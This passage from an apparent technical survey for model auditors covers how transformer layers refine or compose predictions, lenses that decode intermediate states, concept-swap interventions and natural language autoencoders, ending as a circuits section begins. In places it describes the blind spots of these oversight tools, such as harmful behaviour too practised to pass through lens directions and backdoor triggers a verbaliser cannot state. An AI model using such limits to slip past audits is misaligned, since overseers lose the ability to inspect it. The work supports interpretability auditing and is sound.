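The refinement account makes two predictions about what a layer adds to the residual stream. A layer's output is the difference between two successive estimates, so if each estimate is right on average, as Greff and colleagues assumed, the output should average zero over many inputs. This is a weak test for a transformer, because a layer can add a constant vector that later layers learn to ignore.

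The version by Jastrzębski and colleagues gives a better test. Let L(h) be the loss when the unembedding reads the residual stream h directly, with no further layers. A layer that adds f(h) changes the loss to

L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h)·∇L(h)

If the layer refines the current guess, f(h)·∇L(h) is negative, which means that the update points down the loss gradient. In a language model, leaving the final normalisation aside, this product has a simple form. With Δz_t for the change in token t's logit and p_t for its current probability,

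f(h)·∇L(h) = −(Δz_correct − Σ p_t Δz_t)

The update therefore passes the test when it raises the correct token's logit by more than the probability-weighted average of all logits.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and the correct one, "Paris", has a probability of 0.3. If a layer adds 0.5 to the logit for "Paris", the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.35 nats, close to the true fall of 0.32. If the layer adds 5, the formula predicts a fall of 3.5, but the true fall is 1.19, so the test is reliable only for small updates. A layer that writes "France" in a direction at right angles to both unembedding columns scores zero, even if a later layer needs "France" to find the answer. If the model composes its answer step by step, we should therefore see stretches of layers that score near zero, followed by a sharp fall in the loss.

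The test separates the two accounts only if L leaves out the later layers. If L includes them, the gradient also reflects how they turn an earlier layer's "France" into "Paris", so useful layers tend to score negative under either account.

### Smaller updates in the second half

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each update, its direction relative to the residual stream and which later layers it affects, but they did not compute this gradient. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B and 10 random GSM8K problems. An update's size relative to the stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. Part of the drop occurs because the stream grows as layers add to it, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to keep later layers' updates from growing in proportion. Updates partly cancel what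 is already in the stream through most of the first half, then reinforce it from about the middle onwards.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed, relative to its normal size. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rare dependency would show. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though it mattered just as much for the model's predictions. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured only the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top.

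So in this model, late layers work largely independently of each other and mainly serve the next token, while information that later tokens will need is in place by the middle layers. This supports refinement for the second half. In the first half, layers depend strongly on each other, as composition requires. The pattern varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers barely build on each other's results from previous tokens. It starts combining information across tokens at around layer 40, and a single layer does most of the combining.

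Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers), and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. They tested only this one pair of models because the maps took 80 GPU-days to train.

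A chain of dependent steps can also be stretched, so the match does not rule out composition. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-layer transformers on artificial languages with a four-level grammar. The best possible predictor for such a language is a known seven-step algorithm in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. The researchers compared the internal states for translated sentences at each depth. The similarity rose and fell through the transformers much as it did through the algorithm's steps. When they added more layers, the same profile stretched over the greater depth.

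### Why averaging gives a loss of one over depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) splits refinement into two versions and compares both with composition. In the first, procedural assembly, each layer takes a small step along a smooth path, continuing from the layer before. In the second, ensemble averaging, each layer computes its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation, and adding the estimates cancels much of the noise.

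| Regime | Middle-layer updates in a deeper model | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Early layers as in a shallower model; extra layers add higher-level results | No firm expectation | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Smaller | Point in similar directions | Typically 1/ℓ³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Smaller | Nearly unrelated | Typically 1/ℓ |

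The last entry follows from the statistics of averages. Let T be the total change that the middle layers should make, and let layer i add (T + e_i)/ℓ, where e_i is an error with mean zero and variance σ². The ℓ layers together add

T + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

If the errors are independent, their sum has variance ℓσ², and dividing the sum by ℓ reduces the variance to σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the expected excess loss is also proportional to 1/ℓ and halves when the number of layers goes from 24 to 48.

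If the errors are not independent and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/ℓ), and adding layers does not reduce the first term. Copying one layer into every middle position sets ρ to 1, since all the copies share one error. This may partly explain why that replacement did so much damage in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, although layers with different functions would explain it too.

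In procedural assembly, each of the ℓ layers approximates a stretch of a smooth curve with a straight step, with an error that shrinks as 1/ℓ². Independent errors combine to a total that shrinks as 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss, which is the square of the total error, shrinks as 1/ℓ³.

To see which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, on two million tokens of web text, the first and last layers turn it by nearly a right angle, and the middle layers turn it by small, similar amounts. This pattern holds for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% hardly change in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer is roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. Neighbouring updates are only weakly correlated, which is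 evidence against a smooth path.

They also fitted a formula to 203 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of model scaling, after dropping the 40 with the highest loss:

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0

Here m is the width of the residual stream, D is the amount of training data, and L_0 is the loss that no model can avoid. The estimated depth exponent α_ℓ is 1.2 ± 0.3, which agrees with averaging and is far from 3. But a resampling check gave a mean of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That range excludes the main estimate, so at least one of the two error estimates is wrong.

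An exponent near 1 does not prove averaging, because it can also result from incomplete training. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a deeper one whose layers followed a smooth path. The exponent was near 1 early in training and reached 3 by the end. It stayed near 1 for longer when the target predictions were sharply peaked. They set this explanation aside because they are interested in fully trained models. But developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so incomplete training remains a possible explanation.

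The evenness of the updates is also weaker evidence against composition than it appears from the 99.6% figure. It shows how far each layer turns the residual stream, but not what the layer computes. A layer that writes "France" can turn the stream by the same angle as one that reinforces "Paris". Liu and colleagues accept a milder form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. In Pythia-12B, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location and then restored one internal state at a time. The states that brought back the answer "Seattle" fell into two groups, an earlier one over the name itself and a later one near the end of the prompt.

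### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in dependent steps, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, whose questions chain together a known number of facts, and on MATH, which grades its problems by difficulty. They used 20 examples per level. With e_l for the influence of layer l on later layers and tokens, they computed a depth score

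d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

which rises when later layers matter more. It stayed flat as the questions got harder. In single arithmetic prompts, they also overwrote the state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. All the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, including those needed only for the last step, so the model did not seem to work through them in order.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B parameters and to three tasks: HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024 competition problems. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from computing to polishing, and located it in three ways. The first finds where updates begin to reinforce the stream. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate states,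 to find where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum and where the top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers, in the order HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME.

| Model | Updates reinforce the stream | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
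| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.89 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more of their depth on harder tasks. The DeepSeek versions, which developers trained to write long chains of reasoning, also use no more depth than the models they come from. They seem to get better results by writing more tokens, which lets a model store intermediate results in its own text.

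The measurements are too coarse to rule out a modest effect. For Qwen2.5-32B, effective depth on one task ranges from 0.69 to 0.97 depending on the measure, a far larger difference than any change of task produces. The value of 0.07 in the last row corresponds to layer 1 of a 28-layer model and is hardly credible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. All three measures also average over many answer tokens, and most tokens in the written solution to a hard competition problem may be easy to predict.

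*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by making the model answer in one token. Each prompt is a short family story, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories require combining 2 to 10 relationships, with 100 stories for each number. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but many of them did badly at every length.

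Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and used activation patching to follow the information through the model, with about 30 stories per setting. In longer chains, information about the changed word generally spread to later tokens at an earlier layer, so the model spent more layers combining it. The effect was clearer after training on the task. When they updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, answers to harder stories took more layers to settle. These models lost their general language ability and failed on chains longer than those in training. A lighter method that changed only the attention weights avoided both problems, but the layer at which answers became readable hardly varied with difficulty.

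Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in the exceptions to their own results. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used later layers for later steps, while fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic made little difference. Transformers can evidently learn to compose results across layers, but pretraining on general text seems to produce only a limited amount of this, perhaps because the same layers must also be used for every other kind of prediction.

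### When one layer's result directs the next

Several layers can take part in an answer without forming a chain. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) gives a sharper criterion. It compares shallow and deep transformers that can pass the same total amount of information between tokens, and shows that depth helps only when what one layer finds changes what the next one extracts. Similarly, in twenty questions, a player who must submit all the questions in advance does worse than one who chooses each question after hearing the last answer, unless the answers wouldn't change the choice.

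The test task is to infer a hidden vector from examples in the prompt. If the vector comes from a Gaussian distribution, the remaining uncertainty depends on which measurements the model has made but not on their results, so one wide layer should do as well as many narrow ones. If the vector is a path through a branching tree, each result determines which branch to measure next, so many layers should do better than one. Trained models matched both predictions. On the tree task, the deep model beat the best strategy available to a single layer, though it fell short of the theoretical step-by-step strategy.

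Raj and Reddy then replaced the model's keys, which control what its attention extracts, with keys from a prompt about another path. The error was large when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It disappeared when the paths were close together or the replacement began late. This is direct evidence that earlier results steer later layers, but it comes from small models with simplified attention.

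*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) also uses small models and tasks whose correct probabilities are known. In one task, a 6-layer transformer sees pairs from a secret one-to-one matching of 20 symbols and must predict the partner of a new symbol. The ideal prediction gives equal probability to every symbol that has not yet appeared as a partner. The model's uncertainty was within 0.003 bits of the ideal on average, and removing any one layer raised that error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues take this as proof that the model computes in steps that depend on earlier ones. The result shows that every layer is necessary, but removing a layer would also harm a refining model with no layers to spare. A tenfold increase also brings the error to only 0.03 bits.

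In their second, more informative experiment, they trained a 9-layer model, with and without attention in its top two layers, to track a hidden state that changes at random. Both versions were accurate at the training length of 20 steps, with errors of 0.0016 bits without late attention and 0.00008 bits with it. Late attention was essential on longer inputs. At 50 steps, the error was 1.79 bits without it and 0.03 bits with it.

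### Models that repeat their layers by design

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so every pass applies the same operation. If refinement describes a computation well, looping should work, and for some tasks it does. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a model for tabular data with a single looped layer. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using 20% of the parameters.

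Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined two looped language models. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. On Wikipedia text, its top-ranked token after the third pass matches the final one for 92% of tokens, and the KL divergence from the final prediction falls from 1.7 nats after the first pass to 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. This convergence strongly resembles refinement, but it arises partly because Ouro's developers trained the model to give a usable prediction after every pass.

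Ouro also composes steps over its passes. Given "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", its middle layers contain only words for footwear during the first pass, and "Italy" appears in the second. For a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranks first by the end of the first pass. For 47 + 38, the answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth pass. Repeating one operation can therefore do more than refine one guess, because each pass can use what the last one produced.

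Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers a variable number of times, and its developers applied the training loss only to the final output. Wang and Reid ran it with 16 repetitions. Applying the unembedding directly to the core's state gives the model's eventual output token at only 15–25% of positions, and this rate changes little from the first repetition to the last. They could read more with a Jacobian lens, which linearly maps a state to a chosen later point before decoding it. Each map worked only within about two repetitions of its target. Using a series of maps, they found the answer to an easy question by the second or third repetition and in every later one.

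Huginn's answer persists because the model receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition and keeps recomputing the answer; it has little memory of its own. When Wang and Reid cut off this input halfway through the repetitions, the answer's median rank among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon dropped to chance level. When they swapped in the encoding of a different prompt, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even with only four repetitions left.

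### Where an auditor should read

The evidence favours a mixture of refinement and composition. In most of the pretrained models tested, the second half of the layers mainly refines the next prediction, while the first half shows signs of composition. Some larger models also show signs of composition on multi-step questions. Where an auditor should read therefore depends on what they are looking for.

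An auditor who wants to see what the model is about to output can read it at many different layers past the middle, and a few layers more or less should not matter. For a fact or intention that the model carries from one token to later ones, the layers to read depend on the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the skipping experiments suggest reading it by the middle of the model, since the second half contributes almost nothing to later tokens. In Qwen 3 32B, the auditor would have to include the layers around 40.

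An intermediate conclusion is the hardest to find, because it may be readable in only a few layers and at a token other than the last. If it is readable in 4 consecutive layers out of 80, reading one randomly chosen layer has a 5% chance of catching it, even at the right token. Reading every fourth layer is certain to include one of the four. Failing to find the conclusion in a few layers is therefore weak evidence that the model never reached it. Reading only the final layers doesn't solve this problem. Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning had the correct answer to up to half of the 10-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last, though they suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible.

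Before choosing layers, an auditor can test the model with pairs of questions that have one-token answers and differ by one reasoning step. If the longer question's answer appears several layers later, the model is probably composing step by step on that kind of task, and the auditor should scan all layers and tokens. If both answers appear at the same depth, the result is less informative, since the model may have solved the steps in parallel or recalled the answers directly.

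In Ouro, an ablation has to cover every remaining pass, because each pass tends to rebuild what the auditor has removed. In Huginn, only changes within the last two or so repetitions affect the output, so an earlier ablation may do nothing even if it targets the right concept.

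## Reading a model's intermediate state as words

Deleting or skipping layers shows which layers are important, but not what the residual stream contains. To examine the contents, an auditor can decode them into words. A lens is a fixed map that turns the residual stream vector at one layer and token into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the auditor reads the top few entries. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes the same vector in sentences. It makes weaker assumptions about the model than a lens does, but some of its sentences are false. A lens takes little compute but relies on strong assumptions.

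### Five lenses

Every lens discussed here computes

softmax(W_U · norm(M h_l + b))

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding, written with one row per token. The lenses differ only in the matrix M and the offset b.

| Lens | Matrix M | Offset b | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | Identity | None | Nothing |
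| Tuned lens (2023) | Learned for each layer | Learned for each layer | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens (July 2026) | Average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to h_l | None | Backward passes on about 1,000 prompts |
| R-lens (2026) | The same, with a simplified derivative | None | The same |
| J++ lens (October 2026) | The same, with learned weights for different clusters of activations | None | The same, plus fitting the weights and filtering out spurious tokens |

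The final residual stream is h_l plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero. This is reasonable if the refinement account holds, because every layer then pushes the stream towards the same output, and the partial sum already points in roughly the right direction. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the lens, found that GPT-2's decoded states do converge fairly steadily on the final answer. The lens works badly on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured certain tokens whatever the text. At most layers, its average prediction differed from the model's own average prediction by 4 to 5 bits, while the average predictions of a very small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

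The tuned lens corrects two causes of these failures. The later layers' additions do not average to zero, so the offset b adds their typical value. Layers also represent the same information in different directions, so M maps one layer's directions to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues trained M and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version, so an auditor can often reuse a base model's lens on a fine-tuned model.

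The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is the wrong aim if the auditor wants to see an intermediate result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that requires identifying Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by relative depth, and ranked "Mars" lower at best. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its offset, which is the same for every input.

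### Why the J-lens uses an average derivative

The J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues asks what a small change to the current state would make the model say, now or later. Its matrix is

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average runs over tokens t, tokens t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. If only one layer g remains, the final state is h + g(h) and the derivative is I + J_g, where I is the identity and J_g describes how g's output changes with its input. The logit lens keeps only I. The J-lens adds the later layers' average response, which corrects for differences in how layers encode information.

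The J-lens averages over prompts so that its reading of a direction doesn't depend on how one prompt uses the concept. Suppose that strengthening the "France" direction raises the logit of "France" by 0.5 at some later position in each of 100 prompts. In the two prompts that ask for a capital, it also raises the logit of "Paris" by 3. If we used the derivative from only one of those two prompts, we would read the direction as "Paris". Averaged over all 100 prompts, the increases are 0.5 for "France" and 0.06 for "Paris", so the J-lens reading is "France".

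*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why the derivative should cover later tokens. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" immediately, although that word is unlikely to come next. A derivative that covers later tokens can detect this. The review also explains why the derivative has an advantage over the tuned lens, which uses regression. The regression learns whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including results the model has not yet computed, while the derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much of that further processing.

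Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was the most reliable at revealing this concept on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and larger on arithmetic and rhyme planning. The tuned lens came last. The order reverses for predicting the next token, where the tuned lens is best and the J-lens worst, so the choice of lens depends on whether an auditor wants to see intermediate concepts or predict the next token.

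The J-lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. That result alone is unsurprising, since the J-lens is generally a poor predictor of outputs, but the post reports that it also did worse on the task where the theory predicts it should do better. The test computed its averages from only 30 text sequences, and then from 150. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found an advantage in Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10 prompts. GPT-2's size is a more plausible explanation.

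Early layers are difficult for every lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise. One reason is that derivatives from different prompts disagree over long distances, so much of the map cancels in the average. Wang and Reid measured this in Qwen3.6-27B. Across 39 layers, the top decoded token matched the model's final top token only 2% of the time, although the concept "Italy" was still recoverable.

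The R-lens reduces this noise by simplifying the backward pass that computes the derivative. It treats the scale factor in each normalisation as a constant and replaces the MLP's nonlinear function with a simple multiplication. Where an MLP multiplies two signals together, it splits the credit evenly between them. In an example from *R-Lens*, "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 14. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. The difference was largest on the largest model and absent on the smallest ones. These results suggest that the J-lens makes early layers look emptier than they are.

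The J++ lens addresses another source of noise, tokens that contribute erratic derivatives to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a derivative for each cluster, and combine the derivatives with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also adopt the R-lens rules and filter out spurious tokens. They report that the resulting lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but they present this as preliminary, and their short summary gives no figures.

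Even with these refinements, each entry in the ranking is a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and a concept with no single-token name may not appear at all. The ranking also doesn't show how concepts relate, so if it contains "user", "assistant" and "lie", the auditor cannot tell who is lying to whom.

### Does the model use what the lens shows?

A concept in a reading could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of W_U J_l. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors of the concept present and its replacement. The strengths of the two concepts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and the swap is

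h → h + V(c_swapped − c)

If "spider" has strength 3.0 and "ant" has 0.2, the swap gives "spider" 0.2 and "ant" 3.0, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. If both have strength 0.2, the swap changes nothing. A swap can therefore redirect the model only if one concept was more strongly present than the other.

The researchers first tested whether the model's reports depend on these concepts. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the model's intermediate state, the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence on its own, because the lens is built from effects on output tokens. For a harder test, they averaged activations to get a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split each vector into a sum of a few J-lens vectors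 and a remainder. They did the same for the unspoken middle step of two-step questions.

| Test | Share of variance in the J-lens part | Swap of plain J-lens vectors | Swap of the J-lens part | Swap of the remainder | Remainder, with J-lens strengths held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item (new item reaches the top five) | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions (new answer ranks first) | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

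The last column shows that even the remainder's modest effect depends on later layers converting the remainder into something the lens can read. The two-step results are stronger evidence than the naming results because the model never outputs the concept that the researchers swap. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

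Swapping "spider" might have worked only because its vector resembles that of "8". If so, swapping the answers directly should work at the same depth, but swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. The review describes this evidence as convincing, although in its partial reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The J-lens results for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also support step-by-step composition, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top in that order as depth increases.

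A model can also use one concept in several operations. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that ask different things about one item, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap, especially those for small numbers. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept.

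In the tests of control, the model copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction about what to think of. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word in the reading taken partway through the word "crookedly". When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared sometimes, though much less often than when the model was told to focus on it. Without any instruction, the concept almost never appeared. In some versions of the test, merely mentioning a concept had nearly as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. A suspicious word in a reading may therefore come from the prompt and be no evidence of what the model intends.

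### What the lens misses

In the layers where the J-lens works best, about 25 of its vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance of the residual stream. Variance measures size, and the swaps show that size is a poor guide to importance. Still, the remaining 90% or more could include a great deal of processing that the lens cannot display.

Some of that processing affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its intermediate state. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

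In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but the lens could show it only when the task required the model to state it or reason with it.

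When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, across most of the layers where the lens works, two-step questions became almost impossible for the model, but multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Anthropic says the J-lens directions are not involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and simple recall. An auditor can therefore expect the J-lens to show deliberate reasoning more reliably than habitual behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through these directions.

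### Describing an activation in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) by training two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. An NLA is not limited to single tokens and does not assume that the intermediate state resembles an output.

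The method takes an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1. A scaled copy of h replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the verbaliser's prompt, which asks for a description of a vector. The verbaliser then writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z but not h. A learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's state at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

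The training reward for the verbaliser is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so a text scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same error. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled text and gradients cannot pass through it. In practice the reward uses the logarithm of the error, and a penalty for drifting too far helps to keep the text readable.

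This reward does not require the text to make sense. In early runs without preparatory training, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompt to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied.

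They measure reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The value is 0.3–0.4 after the preparatory stage and 0.6–0.8 after full training. This leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, more than the J-lens vectors account for in total, so a good score does not guarantee that the text includes the part the model reasons with.

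Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured informativeness in five settings by testing whether the texts contained facts that the activation should hold. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They also checked whether the two models used a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely harmed reconstruction, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

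Editing the NLA's description of an activation provides a causal test of that description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description suggested a planned rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit references with ones about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on this model.

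The texts also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the texts' claims about the input and check them against the input. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial and found that it stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

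The reward helps explain such errors because it scores how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original, and a false but related detail can improve that match. Consistent with this, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by deleting false but related claims, then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

All these checks concern claims about the input, which an auditor can verify by reading it. Reading the input does not settle whether the model suspects it is being tested. Implausible claims are no easier to settle, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* does not call them false, because they could still describe the model's computation correctly. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activation contains. It may also be unable to put some information into words,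 such as a backdoor's trigger.

Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in December 2025, answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. Developers train them on activations paired with questions whose answers are known from the source text. An auditor can ask an oracle directly about the property of interest, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also produced confident but fabricated explanations. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

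### Checking a reading

Wang and Reid accept a lens reading only if the concept ranks far above chance and its direction also supports an intervention. The checks below extend that standard to the other tools.

1. Calibrate the tool on the model under audit. Use questions with a known intermediate step and record how often, and at which layers, the tool finds it. Without this hit rate, an empty reading means little. On a small model, include the logit lens in the comparison.

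2. Repeat the reading at nearby layers and tokens. A word that appears at a single point is probably noise, although a real intermediate result may last only a few layers. Agreement between neighbouring layers does not rule out a systematic error, because they share most of their contents. With an NLA, sample several texts and trust themes more than details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across nearby tokens were more often true.

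3. Run a control prompt that keeps the wording and topic but removes the suspected cause. A 1,000-token transcript read at 25 layers gives 25,000 readings. If a suspicious word turns up by chance in 1 of every 10,000, the auditor should expect two or three false alarms. It also helps to test whether the text alone gives the same information. A commenter on the review used the J-lens to detect when a model was silently following hints, and its score of 0.746 did not beat a word-frequency method's 0.690 by the margin set in advance.

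4. Intervene on the concept, after writing down what should change. Swap it for an alternative or edit the NLA's text, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Where possible, judge the effect on a one-token answer. In a long response, suppressing a concept may simply stop the model from writing the word, which then alters everything that follows. If nothing changes, try several related directions together before concluding that the model does not use the concept. Wang and Reid saw no effect from removing one direction in one of their tests, but a clear effect from removing ten.

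## Tracing a behaviour to a circuit

Decoding an activation shows what the residual stream contains at one point, but not which parts of the model put it there or how later parts use it. The circuit account is about those connections. It claims that a small set of parts carries out each behaviour, that each part has a distinct role, and that researchers can identify how the parts connect. Any of these claims can be wrong for a given behaviour. The behaviour may depend on thousands of parts, the parts may have no role a person can describe, or several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well.

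### Induction heads step by step

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The pair of heads that continued "Mr Dursley" in the earlier example can produce this prediction in four steps:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds information about "Aunt" to the residual stream.
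2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt".
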